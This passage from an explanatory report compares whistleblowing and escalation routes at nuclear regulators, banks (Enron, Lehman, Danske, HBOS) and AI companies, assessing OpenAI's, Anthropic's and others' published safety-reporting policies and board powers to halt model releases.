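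The new process began while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook under a 2025 executive order. In September 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, sent a letter asking for every formal dissent that staff had filed about those changes, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Lawmakers can make such a request only when staff put their objections in writing rather than just raising them in a meeting.

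### What depends on the licence

The NRC had the most influence at Millstone, and at Davis-Besse after the cavity was found. The reactors were already shut down, and their owners lost money every day until they produced evidence that satisfied the agency. Before the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC would have had to shut down a working reactor, with the immediate costs that its inspector general believed had swayed the staff. Licensing gives a regulator more practical power when a company needs new permission than when the regulator has to withdraw existing permission.

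OpenAI and its competitors don't need a comparable licence to release a model in the United States. An AI company could still copy much of the nuclear system voluntarily by setting up an employee concerns programme, surveying staff department by department, and hiring outside reviewers who report to the board and the chief executive at the same time. A law against retaliation wouldn't require licensing either, since nuclear workers file section 211 complaints with the Department of Labor rather than the NRC. But without a regulator that can hold up the next release, executives can end the reviewers' contract if they dislike the findings, whereas Northeast Utilities had to keep its consultants until the NRC was satisfied.

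Even a licensing regulator needs enough people on site to notice problems. In 2026 the NRC approved changes that it expects to reduce its oversight of reactors by an estimated 38%. Resident inspectors will do fewer routine inspections and spend some of the time helping with engineering inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC argues that the industry's good safety record justifies this, and that the procedures it dropped had found few problems. The number of more serious enforcement actions fell only slightly, from 73 in 2024 to 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Those figures predate the new inspection rules, and if inspectors start to miss problems, the first sign may be a worker's allegation.

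## What happened in finance?

A nuclear worker whose managers ignore a concern can take it to an outside regulator. After financial scandals, lawmakers and regulators instead gave staff a route to the company's own directors. In the best-documented disputes, companies nearly always investigated the employee's report. But they often assigned the investigation to people with a stake in the result, and directors relied on what those people told them.

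### Two routes to the board

In the United States, complaints about a listed company's accounting and auditing go to its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor. Congress created this route in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The committee must have procedures for handling these complaints, and employees must be able to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards*. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set standards for the independence of committee members.

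The rules are much vaguer about what happens after a complaint arrives. The SEC left each committee to design its own procedures, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules addressed what a committee had to do with a complaint. The channel also covers a narrow range of subjects. An accountant who thinks the company is hiding a debt can use it, but it wasn't designed for a risk manager who thinks a lawful lending strategy is reckless or an engineer who thinks a product is unsafe.

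The British rules extend beyond accounting but cover fewer companies. Since 2016, insurers and all but the smallest banks have had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, expects the champion to be a non-executive director. Under the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, the champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing procedures, including those for protecting whistleblowers. The firm must report to its board at least once a year on how well the procedures work. It must also promptly tell the FCA if it loses an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower.

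The champion doesn't have to handle individual reports and has no special power to overrule an executive. When the FCA consulted on the role, many respondents objected that some proposed tasks were unsuitable for a non-executive, and a sizeable minority thought existing oversight was enough. The FCA adjusted the role in response (*PS15/24*, 2015).

### Enron's choice of lawyers

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001. She warned that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" because of deals with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. She also met Lay and advised him not to use Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals.

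Enron hired Vinson & Elkins anyway, and agreed that the firm would not second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Watkins was complaining about the accounting, so this excluded most of her complaint from the review. The lawyers concluded in October that Enron didn't need a wider independent investigation. The chair of the audit committee heard the lawyers' conclusions, but Watkins never put her case to the board. Enron went bankrupt in December. A committee of its own board later found that the limits on the review had largely predetermined the result.

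### Ten minutes at Lehman Brothers

By 2008, US audit committees had complaints procedures and their own budgets. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, was responsible for its global balance sheet. On 16 May, he sent senior finance and risk executives a letter with six allegations. He wrote that nobody had substantiated tens of billions of dollars of balances, that Lehman probably couldn't sell some of its assets at the values in its books, and that some senior internal auditors lacked the expertise for their jobs.

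The audit committee learned of the letter, and its chairman, Thomas Cruikshank, wanted every allegation investigated. The investigation went to Lehman's internal auditors, its finance staff and its outside auditor, Ernst & Young. All three had their own work to defend, because Lee had criticised the internal auditors, the finance staff ran the controls he was complaining about, and Ernst & Young had approved the accounts.

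Beth Rudofker, the head of internal audit, presented the results on 22 July. She had found "no material issues". The papers for Lehman Brothers' *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008) show that the agenda allowed ten minutes for the item and that directors would receive her report only at the meeting. When asked to explain his criticism of internal audit, Lee gave several examples, including that Rudofker herself had failed to follow up a balance properly in 1998. She responded in her slides that he had little experience of her department. The executive in charge of valuation controls helped present the review of valuations.

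Rudofker's team did find support for most of the balances in question, reducing the unsubstantiated total from $34.6 billion to $1.5 billion, and it admitted that the process needed improvement. But the text of one slide gives the wrong figure for accounts between Lehman's own companies, so its breakdown of the $34.6 billion adds up to $40.5 billion. The table below the text has the right figure. A director who had received the slides a day earlier might have noticed the error and asked what else was wrong.

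Lee's most serious allegation never reached the committee. On 12 June, he told two Ernst & Young auditors that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and taken it back about a week later. Lehman used transactions called Repo 105, which were in effect short-term loans secured on its assets. It recorded them as sales, so it appeared to have less debt on the day it reported its finances. The actual amount was $50.4 billion at the end of May.

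Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee the next day and attended two more of its meetings in July, but didn't mention the allegation. One of the two auditors later said he didn't remember Lee raising it, although his colleague had written it down. Cruikshank told the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy that he would have expected to hear about it.

Lehman collapsed on 15 September. If the directors had known about Repo 105 in June, they probably could not have saved Lehman, but they could have insisted on telling investors before it filed its quarterly accounts on 10 July. Lee lost his job in a round of cuts. According to the slides, Lehman had decided to eliminate his position before he sent the letter, and agreed the terms of his departure while the review was still going on.

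### How a warning shrank at Danske Bank

The first investigators at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, were quick and thorough. Howard Wilkinson worked at its Estonian branch, which made about 90% of its profit from customers outside Estonia, many of them Russian. On 27 December 2013, he emailed head office to say that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. Berlingske's *Money laundering Danske Bank* reports that the email went to Robert Endersby, the head of risk management, to the head of the Baltic business, and to the executives responsible for internal audit and for preventing money laundering.

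Danske Bank gave the case to internal auditors from outside its Estonian branch. Within six weeks, the auditors reported that they couldn't identify the source of some customers' money or who really owned the companies. An employee had admitted to three of them that the branch left owners unidentified because naming them could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities asked. Danske's chief executive, Thomas Borgen, suggested stopping new business at once and winding down the rest. This account comes from the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm the bank had hired to investigate.

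The legal department then arranged for an outside consultancy to investigate Wilkinson's allegations, some of which involved senior staff. Two members of the executive board overturned this decision. The legal department gave the investigation to the compliance department instead, with a "full list" of allegations that left several out, including collusion between staff and customers.

Compliance was a poor choice to investigate. The Danish FSA later said that the heads of compliance and legal had both assured it that the branch's processes took particular account of the risks. Compliance was also part of the legal department until September 2014, according to The Global Legal Post. A thorough investigation would have had to examine why both departments had been wrong.

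By June 2014, compliance had verified five of 14 allegations and was still checking two. It had verified the other seven only in part or not at all, and planned very little further work on them. In July, the division responsible for the branch suggested wording for internal audit's next report, including the statement that the allegations "have all been investigated". Internal audit used it in October.

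The directors received much less than the executives who managed the case:

| Source of the warning | What the audit committee learned | What the full board learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson's emails | In January, that there was an investigation, but not that a whistleblower had prompted it; in April, a list of the allegations | In April, a summary of the audit findings and a general spoken account |
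| Consultants' report on 17 serious gaps in controls | A brief summary | The same spoken account |
| Estonian regulator's draft report, September 2014 | In October, that it used "rather harsh language" | Nothing in October; in January 2015, that the final version was critical |

A compliance employee who read the Estonian regulator's summary called it "brutal to say the least" and urged colleagues to tell the chief executive, but the executive board heard that there was no cause for panic. In August, the chairman of the board of directors had visited the branch, where staff showed him 12 slides. One described the non-resident business as "highly profitable", and none mentioned money laundering.

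The directors still knew enough to ask for more information. They had heard about a whistleblower in April and could have asked to read the emails. In June, two of them wanted to know how quickly Danske could leave the Baltic countries, but Borgen thought a faster exit might reduce the sale price. Danske closed the last accounts in early 2016, about two years after Wilkinson's first email. Around €200 billion had passed through the non-resident accounts since 2007, and Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious.

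The law firm Bruun & Hjejle concluded that the directors had not broken any legal duty, because each time they heard of a problem they were also assured that someone was dealing with it. Danske Bank has since called its response "inadequate and too slow". Wilkinson, who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, later gave testimony that was more critical than the firm's findings, according to JD Supra's *Danske Bank Money Laundering Scandal*.

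### HBOS and the directors who disagreed

Paul Moore's case is closer to an AI safety dispute than the others, because it was largely about whether a bank's controls were strong enough for its ambitions. Moore ran regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in 2004. The journalist Ian Fraser reports that Moore says he warned the directors at a board meeting that July that the bank's focus on sales and its weak controls put it at risk. In November, the chief executive, James Crosby, made him redundant. HBOS gave the new, more senior job of group risk director to Jo Dawson, who was not a risk specialist and would oversee the sales business she had previously run.

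Moore took his complaint to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. He said that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well, that Dawson was not fit for the post, and that the retail division resisted challenge. The FSA delayed its approval of Dawson and discussed an outside review with the bank. HBOS's audit committee then appointed KPMG, the bank's own auditor, to conduct the review.

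The FSA knew KPMG had a possible conflict of interest. It suggested that HBOS use a part of KPMG that didn't do audits and get Moore's formal consent, since he was a former KPMG partner. The FSA never made sure that HBOS got his consent, though Moore later said he hadn't objected at the time. HBOS was paying KPMG more than £11 million a year by the time the bank failed, according to domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009).

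KPMG's investigators spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people, and Crosby complained that they had interviewed "far too many people for far too long". They found no evidence that HBOS had removed Moore for doing his job too well, and attributed his removal to his poor relationships with colleagues. The non-executive directors had criticised him so strongly that KPMG thought the case against him was largely incontestable. The FSA approved Dawson after hearing KPMG's preliminary findings, and closed the case in May 2005.

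The FCA and PRA, the FSA's successors, called the choice of KPMG "inappropriate even by the standards of the time" in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). But they thought the FSA's reliance on KPMG's findings had been reasonable, since the FSA had no concerns about the non-executives. Crosby has always denied that he removed Moore for challenging the bank, according to The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back at Crosby claims*. Moore sued and settled out of court, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*.

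The HBOS directors knew Moore, had seen his work and sided with the executives, so neither direct access to the board nor a whistleblowers' champion chosen from the same non-executives would have helped him. Poor relationships are weak evidence against someone whose job is to challenge colleagues. KPMG mainly examined Moore's complaints, which were that HBOS had treated him unfairly and chosen Dawson improperly. Nobody asked it to judge whether the bank was growing too fast for its controls.

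In the month it closed Moore's case, the FSA told Dawson that it was not comfortable that the bank's controls matched its plans for growth. Another senior risk specialist, Angela Smith, had told the FSA in March that senior managers gave little priority to improving risk management. She left a few months later.

HBOS failed in October 2008 and needed a public rescue, but this only partly vindicates Moore. He had complained about the retail division and told the FSA that his relations with the other divisions were good. The FCA and PRA attributed the bank's vulnerability chiefly to risky assets in its corporate and international divisions, too little capital and unstable funding. A serious investigation of his concerns about retail might have led to a wider look at the bank's growth, or it might have missed the worst loans.

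### Boards that acted

In June 2016, board members at Barclays, another British bank, received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior employee, and a senior executive received a second letter. The letters also criticised the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had known the employee at a previous company. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them, but stopped when staff told him he shouldn't. In July, he mistakenly believed he had clearance and asked again. The team got help from a US law enforcement agency but didn't identify the author.

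The board learned of the search in early 2017. It hired an outside law firm, informed the regulators and reprimanded Staley. In May 2018, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined him £642,430. Barclays also cut his past bonus by £500,000. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill and care, but not that he had lacked integrity. He kept his job until 2021.

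The directors took most of the steps that the boards in the other cases had not. They chose outside investigators, went to the regulators and punished a chief executive they wanted to keep. Yet staff could also see that a chief executive had tried to unmask a whistleblower and kept his job. A promise of anonymity is of limited use if the chief executive can order the security team to break it. The champion rule was already in force when Staley began his search, although most of the detailed British rules took effect only that September.

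WorldCom's board acted much faster in 2002. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within about two weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan and announced a $3.8 billion misstatement.

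Cooper had several advantages over Lee and Moore. She ran the department that investigates such problems, and she had accounting entries that Sullivan could not justify. WorldCom had also just replaced Arthur Andersen with KPMG, so the outside auditor had no earlier opinion to defend. Disagreements about future risk rarely come with evidence as clear as a false accounting entry, but a board can still choose an investigator who has never vouched for the decision in dispute.

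### Where the reports failed

Enron, Lehman, HBOS and Danske all investigated their whistleblowers' concerns, but in each case the investigators had worked for the executives or had earlier judgements to protect. This lack of independence was probably a more common cause of failure than directors hearing nothing. The audit committees at Lehman and Danske both knew of the whistleblower and received a list or summary of the allegations, but they could not easily tell what it left out.

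These are a few famous cases, and three of the four companies collapsed, so they are weak evidence of how often boards get such decisions wrong. But the gaps at Lehman and Danske would have been easy to close. The audit committee could have asked for the original report, met the whistleblower without executives present, and shown him the list of allegations before anyone declared them all investigated. Wilkinson could have immediately pointed out that collusion was missing from the list, and Lee could have pointed out that nobody had mentioned the $50 billion.

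### The British rules in 2026

The role of whistleblowers' champion has changed little in two years of regulatory change. The FCA last amended its whistleblowing chapter in January 2026, when it updated a list of other laws with similar duties. Changes to the wider regime for senior managers took effect in April and were mostly administrative. For example, firms can now rely on a criminal records check for six months instead of three. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) also describes a possible second phase with broader reforms, which could affect the champion because banks assign the role under that regime.

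New FCA rules from September 2026 may matter more to people who report. Under these rules, bullying and harassment at firms other than banks can in some circumstances breach the regulator's conduct rules, according to Travers Smith's *Level 20 HR Sponsor Breakfast* (2026). Banks were already partly subject to such requirements. Retaliation often takes the form of exclusion or bullying, and managers at many more firms may now risk a regulatory penalty for it.

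Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed 350 whistleblowing cases in the second quarter of 2025. Only 2.3%, or about eight, led to significant action, and 42% led to low-level interventions, according to Protect (2025), a British whistleblowing charity. Stephenson Harwood's *Preparing for the FCA's non-financial misconduct rules* (2026) reports that the FCA took some form of action in 39% of the 265 reports it closed in the first quarter of 2026. If both sets of figures count action in the same way, the share fell from about 44% to 39%. The behaviour of leaders and senior managers was the second most common subject of the new reports, accounting for 173 of 906 allegations.

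## How can staff at AI companies raise a safety concern?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published at least some of their rules for raising safety concerns, but Google, Meta and xAI had published none by early June 2026. The hypothetical researcher whose cyberattack tests ended early would follow a different process at each company. At nearly all of them, an executive, or someone who probably answers to one, would decide how far her concern was escalated.

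### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. This boundary is awkward because the researcher has to accuse the executive of intentional wrongdoing to get the more rigorous process. She can expect a full investigation if she alleges that he knowingly broke a safety rule, but gets the lighter review if she reports only that he launched with unfinished tests.

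Suppose she accuses nobody. The policy doesn't require the experts who advise Compliance to come from outside the team behind the launch, and Compliance passes concerns upwards only "as appropriate". If her concern goes to senior leadership, it may go straight back to the executive who rejected it. If it goes to the SAG, leadership can overrule the group's advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI end this power. The SSC could halt the release, but the policy gives her no way to send it her concern directly.

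OpenAI's deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving updates apply to reports of misconduct. For anonymous safety concerns, the company promises only that Compliance will tell the person when the review has finished. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to delay a launch during the review, so a review that starts on Tuesday could easily end after a release planned for Thursday.

Under OpenAI's policy, a misconduct report can also go to management. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, and the company may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. The policy doesn't specify who the appropriate manager is when the accused is the chief executive.

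OpenAI's 2026 policy is still an improvement on its first published one, from October 2024. The earlier policy was three pages long and sent reports through the legal team, which, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out, would also have to defend the company in a dispute. The 2026 version has 13 pages, gives Compliance the central role and recognises safety concerns as a separate category.

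### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* announced that staff could report such breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff who didn't want to go to the officer could contact a designated board member, but that person was also an executive.

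Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Jared Kaplan, and complaints about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The revision added reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The RSO is still the default recipient, but staff can choose another senior leader. The board receives quarterly updates and prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve material risks.

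Being able to take a concern to another leader helps if the researcher's dispute is with the RSO personally, but much less if the leadership agreed on the launch together. The board is told promptly only if someone first finds that she is right. Directors would hear quickly about concerns that management had conceded, but might not hear about a disputed one until the next quarterly update, up to three months after the launch.

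What staff can report as a breach depends on what the RSP requires, and Anthropic has loosened it, so staff have fewer firm promises to hold the company to. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever competitors did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

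Anthropic still has some firm requirements, including publishing Risk Reports with detailed information about the safety of its models. If Anthropic hid in a report that tests had ended early, a researcher who objected could probably report a breach. But if it disclosed the gap and explained why it thought the benefits justified the risk, she would have only a disagreement. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review these reports, and they might consider her objection again.

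Anthropic has a broader internal policy on violations of law, company rules and its own standards, but hasn't published it. The company said in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a specific rule, and that a board member or committee can receive reports. The researcher may therefore have a better way to raise a concern than the published document suggests, but outsiders can't check who would decide on it.

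### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google's public code of conduct lists places to report a concern and forbids retaliation, but its detailed policies are internal. Its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) describe a strong system in which staff at Google DeepMind can report to a board member or committee, among others. Google acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90, and staff can escalate internally and to regulators if it misses a deadline. Its whistleblowing team includes AI experts and has a budget to hire outside ones without management's approval.

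As described, this would be the researcher's best route, but it lets people escalate only when an answer is late, so a prompt rejection wouldn't qualify. The 2026 index also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands ranked Google among the bottom three, which gives some reason to doubt the company's self-description.

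Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff but not to the public. By June 2026 it was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and substantial dangers to the public. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's description doesn't mention any board member. A researcher who objected to a launch that the Chief AI Officer had approved would be asking that officer to reconsider it.

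xAI offers her the least. In its 2025 survey answers, it said that its policy covers violations of law, and it selected none of the options for safety concerns that break no rule. Staff can report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. The policy has no timelines and names no specific forms of retaliation. Since the researcher's complaint isn't about a crime, it would probably fall outside the policy altogether.

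The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft in its index, but cites it as a large company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics. Those statistics don't show how Microsoft would handle a dispute over an AI model. Among developers in the index, Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, Alibaba's code of ethics directs reports to a compliance officer, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published a whistleblowing policy.

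The table summarises where the researcher's concern could go at the larger American companies.

| Company | Who receives it | How it could reach a director |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance | If Compliance refers it to the SSC |
| Anthropic (published policy) | The RSO or another senior leader | In a quarterly update, or sooner if substantiated |
| Google | Several offices, an outside party or a director | Directly, by Google's account |
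| Meta (planned procedure) | Governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | No route described |
| xAI | A manager, the legal department or human resources | No route described |

### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing system from 0 to 10 on 29 items, in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It drew most of the items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company scores 0 on any item it has given no information about, so a low score can reflect either a weak policy or an undisclosed one.

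The next table gives the overall scores and the scores for four items that are especially important in a dispute with an executive. The earlier overall scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), and all the other scores come from the 2026 index.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
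| Overall, mid-2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial recipient for reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company's overall score is a poor guide to whether an executive could block a concern. Anthropic ranks first overall but averages only 1.7 across its scores for a separate channel, an impartial recipient and a right to appeal. On the same three criteria, Google averages 7.7, OpenAI 4.3, and Meta and xAI 1.0 each. Google's lead is based on its own description of policies that people outside the company cannot read.

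Some of OpenAI's individual scores are also doubtful. It got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its published deadlines apply only to misconduct. It got 0 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages, although under its policy the anonymous line allows this.

The policy does less to explain why OpenAI received full marks for having a separate channel for concerns about executives. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy's list of contacts for misconduct includes no director. The list only gives examples, so staff may well be allowed to write to a director, but an employee who relies on the policy wouldn't know who would deal with the letter.

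AIWI examined OpenAI's policy more closely, comparing the 2024 version with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU directive. Legal and governance scholars reviewed the analysis, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who co-wrote the study of the British advice line. AIWI then discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

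AIWI's remaining complaints are mostly about what happens when an employee and the company disagree. The policy offers no way to appeal a decision and no direct route to the SSC. It does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and executives. It also doesn't mention regular reports to the board on how the system is working, or the monthly updates to whistleblowers that California law requires. AIWI notes that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. It also cautions against concluding that OpenAI's system is worse than its competitors', since OpenAI has published more of its rules. A broader comparison, AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, found wide differences between seven companies in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews.

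Many current and former insiders whom AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system for raising concerns. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the system, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. Such fears can stop staff from using a written right to go to the board. These answers don't show how common the fears are, because people who speak to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

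### Are the companies' reasons good enough?

OpenAI justifies its light review partly on the grounds that people can disagree about safety in good faith. The policy asks staff who lose an argument to consider whether the decision followed sound reasoning and meaningful debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, and a company can't reopen every decision until everyone is satisfied, but this doesn't justify having no appeal. The nuclear regulator lets its employees appeal in the same kind of technical disagreement. Two days before a launch, an appeal could consist of a page from each side and a short call with a director.

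The case for sending concerns through Compliance is stronger. OpenAI says that Compliance tracks each concern, brings in experts and helps ensure the concern is considered promptly. In the example of 1,000 launches, an expert gatekeeper made the board's information much better. But OpenAI could keep this review and let the researcher send her own account to the SSC if Compliance closed her case. Directors probably wouldn't get too many complaints. Staff at the nuclear regulator rarely use its formal channels, and most people who got a good answer from Compliance would have no reason to go further.

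OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute about the independence of its whistleblowing function are hard to reconcile. It said that the function can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But when asked how the function gets technical expertise, it selected only consulting internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, and not a budget for external AI experts. Both answers could be true if, for instance, the function hires outside lawyers but not outside engineers. Outside engineers matter more to the researcher, however, because at a company preparing a major release, the people who best understand a cyberattack test may all have worked on the model.

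Companies have given weaker reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that its policy applies only to xAI employees. But companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish policies that are also written mainly for their own people. An unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during AIWI's campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

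Trade secrets are a more serious concern. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. In announcing its new policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except in legally protected disclosures, partly because the technology matters to national security. These concerns may justify limits on what an employee tells a journalist, but they don't justify withholding a description of the reporting process or the number of reports a company receives and confirms.

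No AI company in the index earned any points for publishing statistics on whistleblowing cases. Slightly more than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites publish them. The best argument against publishing them is that the numbers at an AI company may be very small. If a company reported that it had received three safety concerns and sent one to the board, colleagues might guess who had raised it. The nuclear regulator withheld survey figures for a similar reason.

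A company could get around this by combining several years of figures or by giving them to an outside reviewer. According to AIWI, Anthropic has already given METR, an organisation that tests AI models, some information about the use of its system during a review of the RSP. For a dispute like the researcher's, the most useful figure would be the share of safety concerns that the company closed without telling a director while the person who raised them still disagreed.

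## What can the boards of AI companies stop?

Taking a concern to a director helps only to the extent that the director has the power to act on it. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a particular model release. At Anthropic, a trust can replace directors but can't itself stop a release. At Google, Meta and xAI, the founders hold enough votes to choose the directors.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

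When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. They secured 20 concessions, each of which Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can halt a release or demand other measures to reduce a risk. It reviews safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and it has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in those areas.

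Other concessions are meant to keep the OpenAI Foundation in control. The company must provide staff and resources to the Foundation free of charge, and it needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell important assets. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its leaders must meet regularly with staff of the attorneys general.

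OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, so outsiders don't know how it defines "safety and security". A launch with unfinished cyberattack tests would surely count, but a cut to the safety team's computing budget might not, even if the cut was why the tests were unfinished.

It is also unclear who would make the company obey. The Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, but nearly all of its members are also company directors. The attorneys general have no such conflict of interest and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but they may not hear of a dispute until long after the launch.

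### The SSC's record

The SSC was much weaker at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee later that year. By November 2025 it had four members, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who led US Cyber Command.

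Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the SSC oversees leadership's decisions to accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. An employee who thinks leadership was wrong to reject a recommendation can therefore appeal to the SSC, if she can reach it.

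In 2025, Kolter wouldn't say whether the SSC had ever held up a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

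This is probably the best public evidence that a board committee can hold up an AI release. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, leaves out when and why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the SSC's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that did little harm to the company. A harder test would be a long delay to an important product while a competitor was about to release its own. It is also not publicly known whether any of the delays began with a concern from staff.

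Informal delays may help the hypothetical researcher more than formal ones. She wants the missing tests run, and a director can make that happen by asking to see the results before the final review. This would delay the launch without requiring directors to vote against the chief executive, which they are reluctant to do.

### Who does the committee's work?

The committee has to know which tests are missing before it can ask for them. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to give out grants, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

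Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. A board committee doesn't need its own researchers, but it does need someone with time to read test results and talk to the people who produced them. The critics are campaigners, and the agreement on what support the company provides is private, so the committee may have more help than they know about. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people work for the SSC.

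The overlap between the boards grew in July 2026, when OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027. OpenAI features both men's companies as customers on its website. Altman is the only director who is also an executive, so most directors are independent on a narrow definition. But Not For Private Gain argues that a majority have business ties that could affect their judgement. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in place after a listing.

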